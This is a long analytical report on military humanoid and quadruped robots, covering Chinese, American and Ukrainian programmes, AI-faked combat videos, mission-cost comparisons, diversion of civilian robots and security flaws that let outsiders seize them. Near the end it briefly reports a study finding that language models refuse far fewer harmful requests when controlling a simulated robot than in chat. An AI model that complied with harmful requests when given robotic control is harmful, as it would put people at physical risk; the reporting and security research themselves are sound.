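Norinco unveiled its latest humanoid on 3 December 2026, four days before the opening of the Zhuhai air show, China's largest. The robot is about the size of an adult and wears a helmet and body armour over a camouflaged body. CCTV's footage from a weapons test range shows it crouching, crawling, working with three robot wolves and placing a demolition charge. *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (Noude, 2026) describes the charge as a dummy.

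Noude's headline says the humanoid directs the wolves. But according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026), the humanoid can exactly copy the movements of an operator wearing remote-control equipment. If an operator was wearing it in those scenes, a person was directing the wolves through the humanoid. CCTV says the robots are paired because the wolves scout, fire and provide support, while the humanoid handles things built for human bodies, such as doors, vehicle hatches and control panels.

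CCTV also said there are versions for engineers, scouts and troops who deal with chemical hazards. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) calls these prototypes and reports that it is not known whether any combat unit has the robot. Foreign sales may also be difficult, because China announced export restrictions on legged robots three days before the unveiling, according to Geo News' *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026), a Reuters report. The footage is good evidence that Norinco has a working prototype and wants people to think of the robot as a soldier, but it is little evidence of how the robot would cope with a door it had never seen.

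### The United States

The US armed forces have tested Chinese quadrupeds as well as American ones. In September 2023 the Army obtained a waiver from rules favouring American-made goods to buy two Unitree Go2s. According to the procurement records, American manufacturers did not offer enough robots "of a satisfactory quality". Martina could not establish whether the Army bought the Go2s.

Later that month, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in an exercise so that they could fire it remotely. The robot carried the launcher, but a person still made the decision to shoot. The test suggests that soldiers can arm a cheap civilian quadruped without designing a new machine. It is much weaker evidence that they would want to in a war, where the robot would have to carry the launcher over rough ground, keep its radio link and hold still enough to aim.

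The clearest example of armed forces buying these robots is the Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics. The company has shipped about 1,000, most of them to military and government customers. Some have carried weapons in tests. In 2024, Military.com reported that the US Army had sent one with a rifle on a rotating mount to Saudi Arabia to test it against drones. But we can't tell from total shipments how many customers armed their robots, and the surveillance and search work that Ghost builds them for requires only cameras and other sensors.

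The U.S. Army's xTechHumanoid competition invited companies to submit five-page proposals for humanoid technology between August and October 2025 (*xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). According to Reuters, the Army listed possible roles including reconnaissance, obstacle clearing, work with hazardous materials, and "offensive and defensive missions" in towns. The Army made up to $1.25 million available for follow-on contracts.

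The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (2026) reported. Five won, but only one of the five had built a humanoid. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the winners were:

- the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, for a humanoid
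- ACEs Group, for a power system designed for humanoids
- Hydroplane, for light, compact generators
- RAS Labs, for fingertip sensors that detect pressure and slipping
- Velocity Explorations, for software that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot

The Florida robot, Alex, has 29 joints, impact-resistant actuators and ballistic protection. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that it combines AI with human control. The other awards address weaknesses that civilian users know well. Two went to power supplies, and the military group behind the competition now plans to work on power and energy limits. Having to recharge a G1 every two hours is a nuisance in a laboratory, but on patrol someone would have to carry spare batteries, which removes part of the reason for bringing a robot.

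The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, described the programme as a way to survey the industry and move promising technology along quickly. That seems fair, since the Army set out to learn what companies could build, which comes much earlier than ordering humanoids for a unit.

Foundation, an American start-up with Eric Trump among its investors, is more openly interested in armed humanoids. The Pentagon has awarded it $24 million to develop and test humanoids, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots*. That page is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, so the figure is less reliable than one from a contract record. If the figure is right, Foundation's funding is about 19 times the sum available to the winners of the Army's competition. Funding for research and testing doesn't mean that the Pentagon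 has decided to field the robot.

### Ukraine, Israel and Russia

Foundation has taken its humanoid, Phantom, to Ukraine. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says the robots moved supplies between indoor and outdoor areas and mapped the insides of buildings. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which summarises a Euronews interview with Pathak, gives no independent confirmation from a Ukrainian unit and does not specify how many robots took part, how near the front they were, how often they failed or whether someone was steering them. His description could cover anything from carrying a box across a yard ten kilometres from the fighting to resupplying soldiers under fire.

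The trials do seem to have exposed problems with the hardware. Foundation says they led it to redesign the robot for outdoor use. The company's specifications for the next version, Phantom 2, include waterproofing, dust protection and a load of about 80 kg, up from 25 to 30 kg. It also says the robot can withstand almost 100 g in a fall, compared with 12 to 15 g before. These figures are also unconfirmed, and the load is high for a humanoid. AVIC's Fengxing-001, which weighs 80 kg, walks with 20 kg. But the list of changes is a believable record of what went wrong, because water, dust and falls are likely to damage an indoor robot on a battlefield.

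Pathak expects to start testing weapons on Phantom in 2027, so the work in Ukraine counts as an unarmed field trial. In September 2026, Fedorov was still calling for a first confirmed battlefield result from a humanoid.

Quadrupeds have gone further, to operational use in a war. In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the Israeli army was using Vision 60s in Gaza to scout ahead of its soldiers. The robots were unarmed and remotely controlled, but a scouting robot can still contribute to an attack, since soldiers may act on what its cameras show. In Ukraine, soldiers demonstrated unarmed quadrupeds from a British supplier to journalists in August 2024. The aim was to send them into trenches and buildings before people.

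Russia's best-known example is weaker evidence of military use. At an arms fair near Moscow in August 2022, a Russian company exhibited a quadruped carrying a grenade launcher. The robot appeared to be a Unitree Go1 under a black cover. The exhibit showed that someone could mount a launcher on this type of robot, as the US Marines did a year later, but it was not evidence that Russia had a robot force.

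### Faked footage

Most people know about military robots from short videos, and some of the most popular videos are fake. A fake 48-second clip, which millions of people may have seen in February 2026, showed a dozen humanoids firing machine guns on a shooting range in front of snowy mountains. One post called it a Unitree shooting test and drew more than 1.5 million views on X. Another claimed that China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers.

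*Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026), an investigation for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, showed that the clip was AI-generated. The robots looked like Unitree's G1, but the company name on their chests kept disappearing. One robot walked straight through a stack of sandbags. Another reloaded its gun, and the magazine vanished within two seconds. A ballistics expert also noticed that at least two shots ejected no cartridge cases.

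A second clip, with humanoids and quadrupeds fighting among ruined houses, came from the same user of the Chinese video site Bilibili, who had labelled it as AI-generated and for entertainment only. Before it spread on other networks, someone added a logo and captions to make it look like a report by CCTV's military channel. People reposted it without the original label, and one post that called it real reached more than 680,000 views in less than a day.

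These fakes mislead viewers about what the robots can do as well as how many there are. The humanoids in the first clip run, kneel, aim, reload and cross obstacles without a mistake. The real G1 failed every object-handling task in the RoboColosseum tests. Changing a magazine takes two coordinated hands and a firm grip on a small part. Current humanoids find this kind of work difficult, but someone who took the clip as real would think the problem was solved.

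Deutsche Welle used a watermark on the second clip to find the labelled original on Bilibili, and searched for a still image from the first to find a sharper copy on YouTube, where the errors were easier to see. Tracing a video to its source is likely to remain useful longer than looking for melted hands, since video generators keep improving. It also helps to check whether independent journalists were there, as they were in Cambodia, and whether anyone has named the unit and the place. A real video can still mislead if it leaves out failed attempts or the person operating the robot.

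Armed forces also make synthetic footage. Reuters reported that in December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and quadrupeds overwhelming Taiwan's defences. Because the release was official, it shows the message the command wanted to send, but it is no better evidence of what the command's robots can do than the Bilibili clips are.

Fakes also make genuine footage easier to dismiss. Steinwehr said that debunking the two clips did not rule out real weapons tests with Unitree robots. State television had already broadcast a modified Unitree quadruped firing a rifle, and a viewer who has learned that the robot soldiers are fake may well assume that the quadruped is too.

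## Are legged robots worth arming?

For most combat jobs in 2026, a small drone or wheeled vehicle costs less than a legged robot and works at least as well. Legs are an advantage inside buildings, tunnels and ships, but a quadruped usually costs less than a humanoid. An army would need a humanoid only for jobs that require hands as well as legs, and humanoids are still unreliable at those.

### Four machines compared

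Most of the figures below for legged robots come from their makers, and most of those for vehicles come from the war in Ukraine. An armed ground vehicle costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports loads of up to 450 pounds (about 200 kg) for ground vehicles. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* gives a price of up to $1,000 for a small attack drone (Bidochko, 2026).

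| | Humanoid | Quadruped | Wheeled or tracked vehicle | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | under $6,000 to $99,000 (civilian models) | $1,600 to over $165,000 | $10,000 to $30,000, armed | up to $1,000 |
| Load | 4 to 20 kg | 7 to 25 kg | up to 200 kg | a few kg |
| Endurance | about 2 hours | 1 to 4 hours | 12 hours on one recorded trip | under an hour |
| Speed | 42 km/h on a track, 6 km/h over obstacles | 15 km/h (Norinco's wolf) | up to 15 km/h | often over 100 km/h |
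| Firing a gun | easily unbalanced | steadier | steadiest | usually explodes instead |
| Repair | at least 23 joint motors, plus hands | 12 joint motors | few moving parts | crews replace it |
| Buildings | stairs and, in principle, doors | stairs; doors only with an arm | mostly ground floors | open windows and doors |

Recoil is a bigger problem for a humanoid than for other ground robots. A 4-gram rifle bullet fired at 900 metres per second pushes the gun back with 3.6 newton-seconds, and the escaping gas adds to that. At ten shots a second, the average push is at least 36 newtons. If a G1, which weighs 35 kg, held the gun a metre above the floor, the push would tip the robot backwards with a torque of at least 36 newton-metres. To stay upright, it would need its centre of mass at least about 10 cm in front of its heels, so it would probably have to lean into the gun as a soldier does.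 A quadruped of the same weight with a gun half a metre up faces half the torque, and its back feet are much farther behind its centre of mass.

Noise is harder to compare, because armies rarely publish measurements. All four types usually run on electric motors, but a drone's rotors are loud at close range, and a legged robot makes noise each time a foot hits the floor. Noone (2026) writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that the Russian squad near Dobropillya never heard the machines that killed it, though no survivor could confirm this.

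Simple machines are also easier to repair. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people who make spare parts and return robots to use within hours. Even so, *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the vehicles are difficult to operate in large numbers because manufacturers don't share common standards. A workshop that struggles to stock parts for wheeled vehicles would find it even harder to stock parts for humanoid hands.

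### The case for legs and hands

The most obvious advantage of legs is that they can climb stairs. James Pritchett, who lectures in war studies at Hull University, told Metro that humanoids "make sense in a complex urban environment". iHLS's *A New Combat Partner* adds that they could open doors and carry equipment through places built for people. Chou, the Taiwanese researcher, told Reuters that humanoids with better balance, perception and endurance could also be useful in tunnels and ship interiors. Ships have ladders, raised door sills and narrow hatches that would stop most vehicles.

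Legs could also make the operator's job easier. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute article, once spent nearly forty minutes driving a tracked robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of the ground just ahead of the tracks. On a legged robot, the locomotion policy could handle the footing for the operator.

Drones can't always get into a building. In late February, Russian soldiers in a school in Kupiansk covered every window with nets to keep exploding drones out, according to Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*. A Ukrainian officer planned an assault with ground robots instead, one of them carrying thermobaric rockets. An army willing to blow up a building may have no use for legged robots. Legs matter more if the army wants to search the rooms, capture people or keep the building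 standing. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes clearing urban buildings as a job that still takes soldiers.

The argument for giving a robot hands is that it could use equipment an army already owns. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, wants its Phantom to handle "any kind of weapon that a human can", according to the Time article *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026). But a gun on a fixed mount is steadier than one in two robot hands, and an operator can fire it electrically. Hands are more useful for other tasks, such as opening a door or moving a chair out of the way.

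Legs help most in places where radio works worst. Rivero's team often lost contact with its robots around buildings and ditches, which was the most common cause of failed missions. A robot in a tunnel or below deck would need a cable, a chain of relays or enough autonomy to continue alone. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), the head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous.

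### China's building-clearing study

The most specific published plan for such robots is the August 2025 study by researchers at NUDT, the PLA's research university. Reuters reports that the researchers modelled an urban assault force with six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles. Two assault teams shared the robots and worked with ground troops to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room. They assumed equipment that they thought could be available in five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

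The study is a model, not a trial, so it can't show whether robots will be good enough by then. It is also weak evidence for humanoids in particular, because robot dogs and vehicles could fill the same six places. In the study, the robots are meant to work alongside soldiers, which is a more modest plan than replacing them.

They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, what rules of engagement they would follow or how they would deal with civilians. Any estimate of what the robots would add to an assault depends on these choices. The weapons affect how much weight each robot has to carry and how much recoil it must absorb. The rules of engagement and the handling of civilians affect speed, because a team that may shoot at anything that moves can clear a building much faster than one that has to check who is behind each door.

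### What Ukraine has learned

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The count includes only successful missions, and units have a reason to overreport them because they earn points to spend on equipment. But the growth is too large for overreporting to explain much of it.

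Bidochko reports that combat accounts for only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, while about 95 percent involve supplies or evacuation. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Most of these jobs suit wheeled or tracked robots because they involve moving heavy loads along known routes.

The vehicles have to cover supply routes of 15 to 20 km, but many early models had a control range of only 2 to 5 km. One evacuation near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to cover about 12 km each way. A Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. Legs might help the robots cross rough ground but wouldn't protect them from drones.

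Drones also threaten larger attacks. In November, Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack by 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons. Russian drones defeated it, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack may succeed. The same defeat would matter much more if each robot cost $150,000.

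Russia is losing ground robots as well, though the totals are uncertain and come from Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 Russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers the year to mid-September. By late November Ukraine claimed more than 4,000 hits, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The higher count may include every hit, and the General Staff's only destroyed vehicles.

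Analysts disagree about whether robots can hold ground. Robert Tollast of RUSI thinks they would probably struggle, and in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* he compares them to tanks without infantry. But according to the Modern War Institute, the 3rd Assault Brigade had one ground robot hold a fighting position for over a month. One robot holding one position doesn't show that robots could hold a whole front, and an army spokesperson told Small Wars Journal that there is never enough battery life or ammunition.

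### The cost of a mission

Multiplying each machine's price by the chance of losing it on a mission gives a rough way to compare them.

| Machine | Price | Chance of loss | Cost per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | $150,000 | 20% | $30,000 |
| Wheeled vehicle | $15,000 | 30% | $4,500 |
| Cheapest Go2 | $1,600 | 100% | $1,600 |
| Attack drone | $1,000 | 100% | $1,000 |

The humanoid costs almost seven times as much per mission as the vehicle, even though it survives more often. If its chance of loss stayed at 20 percent, its price would have to fall to $22,500 ($4,500 ÷ 0.2) to match the vehicle. The Go2 costs less per mission than the vehicle even if it is lost every time, so a cheap quadruped could make sense as a disposable scout for a stairwell. However, it can carry only 7 or 8 kg, and a drone is cheaper still if it can enter through an open window.

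A 30 percent chance of loss per mission is realistic for the worst parts of the front. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that ground robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four, so the loss rate has risen from 7 or 8 percent to roughly 25 to 33 percent. But the rate can't be that high everywhere. According to Griessel, Ukraine may receive up to 50,000 ground vehicles this year, or about 4,200 a month. If missions continue at October's pace, that supply could sustain losses of at most about 13 vehicles per 100 successful missions. With a 13 percent chance of loss, the vehicle costs about $2,000 a mission, and the humanoid's price would have to fall below $10,000.

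Some humanoids, including the G1, already cost less than $22,500. But the G1 can lift very little and is not built for a battlefield. A military humanoid would have to be much stronger and tougher at a similar price. For supply runs, an army would also have to consider how much each machine can deliver. If the vehicle delivers 200 kg and the humanoid 20 kg, the illustrative cost is $22.50 per kilogram for the vehicle and $1,500 per kilogram for the humanoid.

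The comparison changes if only the humanoid can do the job. If the job is to climb down a ladder into a ship, open a heavy hatch and look inside, the vehicle can't get there, so its lower cost is irrelevant. The army then has to compare the humanoid's $30,000 cost with the risk to a soldier, or with the consequences of leaving the hatch closed.

Ukraine sent seven ground robots to rescue a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and lost six of them before the seventh brought him back, Bidochko writes. At $15,000 each, the six lost robots would have cost $90,000. If saving one life justifies spending that much, a $30,000 mission would be worthwhile if it spared a soldier a one-in-three risk of death, and probably at a much lower risk, since Ukraine might well have paid more. But if the robot opens the hatch on only one attempt in four, each success costs $120,000. Before paying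 that, a commander would want to know whether a quadruped with an arm could do the same job.

### What would change the answer

Lower prices would help most for rugged robots. The average price of a humanoid fell by about 19 percent in a year. If the price of a $150,000 military model fell at the same rate, it would reach $22,500 in about nine years. This is only a rough estimate, because part of the fall in the average may come from companies selling more small robots.

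With longer battery life, a humanoid could reach the fight by itself. At 6 km/h, the speed of the winner of the Beijing obstacle race, a 15 km approach takes two and a half hours, longer than a G1's battery lasts. Until batteries improve, a vehicle would have to carry the humanoid most of the way, and the humanoid would share the vehicle's risk from drones and mines.

Better hands could matter more than either, because they would increase the number of jobs that only a humanoid can do. Reliably opening unfamiliar doors would be a useful start. But developers can put good hands on other bodies too. The Shanghai government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025) describes Centaur, a Chinese state company's robot with two arms and a lower body that combines wheels and legs. If it works as well as described, it could take over some of the indoor jobs people expect humanoids to do.

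Ukraine has started a grant competition for combat humanoids, but Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to win out in the short term because of cost and technical limits. RAND expects ground robots to support the fight for now, not lead it. Parakilas sees substantial obstacles to humanoids in the near term, but thinks it would be foolish to rule out rapid progress.

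The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke give a different reason for doubt in Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*. They argue that AI is better at the thinking involved in war than robots are at replacing soldiers' bodies, so they expect people under AI command to beat teams of robots under human control. Robots' recent progress in running weakens this argument a little, but their difficulty using their hands supports it.

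The more optimistic forecasts have different standards for success. Davis forecasts practical battlefield humanoids in five to ten years, which matches the NUDT researchers' assumption. Wang Yonghua forecasts widespread use if the technology improves and mass production becomes cheap. A July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper argued that humanoids could eventually move "from supporting combat toward primary combat", Reuters reports. Fedorov's challenge is much easier to meet because it requires one confirmed battlefield result by about March 2027. A single humanoid could achieve that while wheeled vehicles still did nearly all the work.

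## How could a civilian robot become a weapon or a spy?

A civilian robot could become a weapon or a spy through diversion or seizure. In diversion, someone buys the robot and arms it, or passes it to an army that does. In seizure, an outsider takes control of someone else's robot, or watches and listens through it. Armed forces and companies have already diverted civilian robots, often on camera. The evidence for seizure comes mostly from security researchers, who have shown that it is possible but have not published a confirmed case of a criminal or government doing it.

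### Buying a robot and arming it

Very little stops a buyer from arming a quadruped. Manufacturers design many of these robots to carry equipment of the customer's choice, such as cameras and gas sensors, and a robot can't distinguish a sensor from a weapon of the same weight. Many models also have open software interfaces, so owners can write their own control programs. Research laboratories need this openness, but it also lets customers adapt a robot without the maker's help.

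Customer checks and terms of sale like Boston Dynamics' offer limited protection. Someone who buys a robot second-hand may never have agreed to the terms, and an army that breaks them can easily do without the warranty. Unitree was one of six companies that pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots, but the pledge does not bind their customers.

### The route through Chinese universities

Nobody outside China has established how the PLA got the Unitree robots in its videos. Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. In July 2025 the investigative firm Kharon published a possible explanation, based on Chinese procurement records from 2018 to May 2025. It found that at least eight universities that bought from Unitree held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing, and that at least five were on US or Canadian export control lists. Unitree faced no such restrictions at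 the time.

In 2020 the United States put one of these customers, Harbin Institute of Technology, on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, for seeking American technology for Chinese missile programmes. Another customer, North University of China, has long done weapons research for the PLA. In documents from December 2022, it described a Unitree purchase as being for "weapon science and technology". Other purchases look more ordinary. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March 2025, including ten humanoids, and said the purchase was for research and student training.

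These robots could be useful to an army without leaving campus. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California San Diego, told Kharon that universities usually serve as research hubs and do not produce weapons directly. For example, a laboratory could use a few civilian robots to develop aiming software, which the army could later run on a different machine.

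The clearest example of diversion comes from a vocational college in Chongqing, which in July 2025 posted footage of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree quadrupeds. One carried a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across an athletic field and set a target alight. State media said students, staff and a military training team had developed the demonstration together. So arming a quadruped does not seem to require a specialist weapons laboratory, although the military team may have done the hardest parts.

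Two months before Kharon's study, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on China's Communist Party, made broader claims in a letter. Its best-documented claim is that Unitree supplied robots to Chinese police, for which it cites a 2021 contract notice from Tianjin's special police. Other claims have weaker support. The letter states that Unitree sold robots to Beihang University, but the title of the tender record it cites mentions only a force-feedback glove. It also reports a formal partnership between Unitree and Jianshe, a company involved in building the robot wolf, but its sources are a social media post and an article whose title calls the cooperation speculation.

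Unitree replied in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. The Chongqing exercise and the rocket launcher that US Marines put on a Go1 are both consistent with that. But the reply doesn't settle whether Unitree knew, or should have guessed, what some customers would do. North University's documents stated a weapons purpose, but there is no public evidence that Unitree's sales staff read them.

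Nobody has publicly traced a particular robot from a university's order to a military exercise, and the PLA could have bought its robots from a shop. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions, but we can infer little from its silence. Austin Wang of RAND told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 restrict what anyone can publish about the military, so Unitree might break the law by disclosing anything more it knows about how the PLA uses its robots.

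### Incentives instead of orders

In *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, the policy analyst Charles Sun (2026) accepts that Unitree's reply is more or less true. Sun argues that China doesn't need to order a company to help the army. Under military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian industry and research to military needs, ordinary business incentives can draw a successful company towards defence work.

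China's industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", which gives it tax advantages, subsidised finance and access to public buyers. Unitree reported 75.9 million yuan ($10.6 million) in tax incentives for the first nine months of 2025, equal to about a quarter of its profit for the whole year. The company is based in a Hangzhou high-tech zone where a local government office is responsible for coordinating military-civil fusion. According to a government document cited by Kharon, emergency state funding brought Unitree "back to life" in 2017, when it might have collapsed.

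Unitree also depends on universities for sales. Research and education accounted for 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the same nine months. By 2017, more than 150 Chinese universities had credentials for classified weapons research, and a government directive that year told universities to do more defence work. A company that sells widely to Chinese universities will therefore sell to some military researchers, even without seeking them out.

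Standards committees are another link between civilian robot makers and the military. In November 2025 the industry ministry appointed Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, vice chair of a new national committee on humanoid robot standards. The committee also includes an institute from a state defence electronics group and several universities with close military ties. If those members persuaded the committee to require jam-resistant radio in a civilian standard, for example, a company that followed the standard would make its robots more useful to the army.

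Sun documents these links well, but the claim that they make military use the default outcome is harder to test. Sun found no reference to the military in Unitree's 364-page prospectus and concluded that "the absence is itself the evidence". By that reasoning, the prospectus would support the claim whether or not it mentioned army contracts. Sun also gives no example of a military requirement that the committee has written into a standard, and many companies that will never be involved with weapons presumably get the same tax breaks.

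American universities do defence research too, and the US Army and DARPA paid for much of the work behind cheap quadrupeds. Sun answers that outsiders find it much harder to see what happens to equipment once it enters a Chinese university. This makes checking customers less effective, because a company could refuse every military buyer and still supply the army through a university robotics department.

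### Private owners and criminals

An American company has already sold the public a robot dog with a flamethrower, called the Thermonator. The House committee's letter lists it among products from American firms that resell Unitree robots. The flamethrower comes attached, so a buyer needs no engineering skill.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or an armed group attacking anyone with a legged robot. Drones are probably the main reason. Armed groups and drug cartels have been dropping explosives from small drones for years, so they already have the equipment and experience. A small attack drone is also cheaper than any Go2 and can cover 500 metres in about 18 seconds, while a fast quadruped takes two minutes. The quadruped has to get past fences and closed doors, and people nearby can see it coming and perhaps knock it over.

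Few crimes depend on a quadruped's ability to climb stairs or carry loads, and a person can usually do the same job. This could change as cheap robots get better at handling objects and more of them reach the second-hand market.

### Taking over someone else's robot

An outsider who controls a robot has a camera, and often a microphone, that can move around a building. They may also have a way into the owner's computer network. Researchers have found serious flaws in several legged robots, and in household robots that pose the same privacy risks.

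| Made public | Robot | What an outsider could do | Machines affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Unitree Go1 | watch live video and sometimes take control | 1,919 had connected to the service | service shut down |
| September 2025 | Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | take full control from nearby | no published count | maker said it had completed most fixes |
| October 2025 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | take full control | no published count | none reported |
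| February 2026 | DJI Romo vacuum cleaner | use cameras and microphones, see floor plans | nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | fixed |
| July 2026 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | watch, steer and lock out the operator | no published count | none reported |
| August 2026 | Unitree G1 EDU | take full control, in one case from nearby | no published count | partly fixed; later update not independently checked |

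Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre examined their own Go1 robot dogs and found that Unitree had installed a remote access service on them. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that outsiders could use the service to locate the robots and watch through the cameras of any that were online. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. According to CyberInsider, most of the 1,919 robots that had connected to the service did so from Chinese internet addresses.

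In a detailed reply, which appears in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree said that the Go1 was offline unless the customer chose otherwise, that very few were online, and that it had shut down the service on 29 March 2025. The researchers counted every robot that had ever connected, so their figure doesn't contradict the claim that few were online at once. But Unitree was slow to act. The timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from a hackers' group that publishes security flaws, begins in December 2023, when the researchers reported a suspected problem to Unitree. The company blocked the access more than 15 months later, two days after the researchers went public.

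The flaw made public that September was more serious, because it affected newer robots and gave an attacker complete control. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and that the company stopped replying in July. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 by then. Makris said the researchers had tried to warn the police before publishing but got no answer. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

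Unitree seems to have handled the 2026 case better. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, the version of the G1 for researchers and developers. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree corrected part of the problem in its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published the findings. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a software update on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team and received $6,700 for reporting flaws. Laflamme also showed that the attack could pass from one G1 to another, but tested this with only two robots in one room, and nobody has shown that it would spread through a large fleet.

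Someone may also be able to misuse a robot controlled by a language model just by asking it to do something harmful. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) found that leading models refused 73 percent of harmful requests in text, but only 18 to 25 percent when controlling a simulated robot.

### What the robots send to their makers

A robot can also pass on information without anyone hacking it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of a G1's internet traffic. Every five minutes, without telling its owner, the robot sent outside servers a report on its battery, the temperature and torque of its joints, its orientation and the software services it was running.

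The paper calls the robot a "trojan horse" and warns of corporate espionage, but the researchers could not confirm that any audio or video left the robot. They found only that it captured both and had software that could send them. Its reports were about 4.5 kilobytes each and averaged roughly 120 bits per second, far too little for video. But the researchers also measured about a million bits per second on the same connection, and the paper does not explain the difference. The higher rate might have been a short burst of traffic, or the robot might have been sending something besides the reports.

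The lead author founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company with a commercial interest in drawing attention to such risks. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If the September 2025 flaw could affect the G1, its security may be the best they have seen and still be weak.

Where the data goes matters because Chinese law can require companies to help the country's intelligence services. The House committee's letter cites a Unitree privacy policy under which the company stores user data in China. Unitree says its servers for updating robots abroad are outside mainland China. Both statements can be true, because a company can send updates from one country and store data in another.

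The risk also depends on where the robot works. A spy may have little use for the floor plan of a university laboratory, but a prison's floor plan could help someone plan an escape. According to the letter, one American vendor planned to put 100 Unitree robots into a state prison system and aimed to eventually reach 1,000.

### Household robots and American robots

The largest confirmed exposure involved robot vacuum cleaners. Software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 machines. He could have watched and listened inside strangers' homes, but he reported the problem instead.

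DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff found the flaw in late January, that the company has fixed it, and that it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. According to TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*, the repair was not complete when the story first came out. DJI also lists three security standards to which the Romo is certified, but certification evidently does not guarantee that a maker has secured the servers behind a robot.

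Another researcher found that one Shark vacuum cleaner could send commands to others. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that about 674,000 machines in one server region gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. These machines might have been at risk, but the researcher tested the flaw only on two that he had bought. Shark's maker fixed the problem in July 2026.

Finding such flaws used to take more expertise. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examines consumer robots, including lawnmowers and window cleaners, and argues that generative AI has removed much of the protection that came from attackers' lack of specialist knowledge. Azdoufal's experience fits that argument, though most owners aren't engineers as Azdoufal is. The same tools can help manufacturers find flaws before attackers do.

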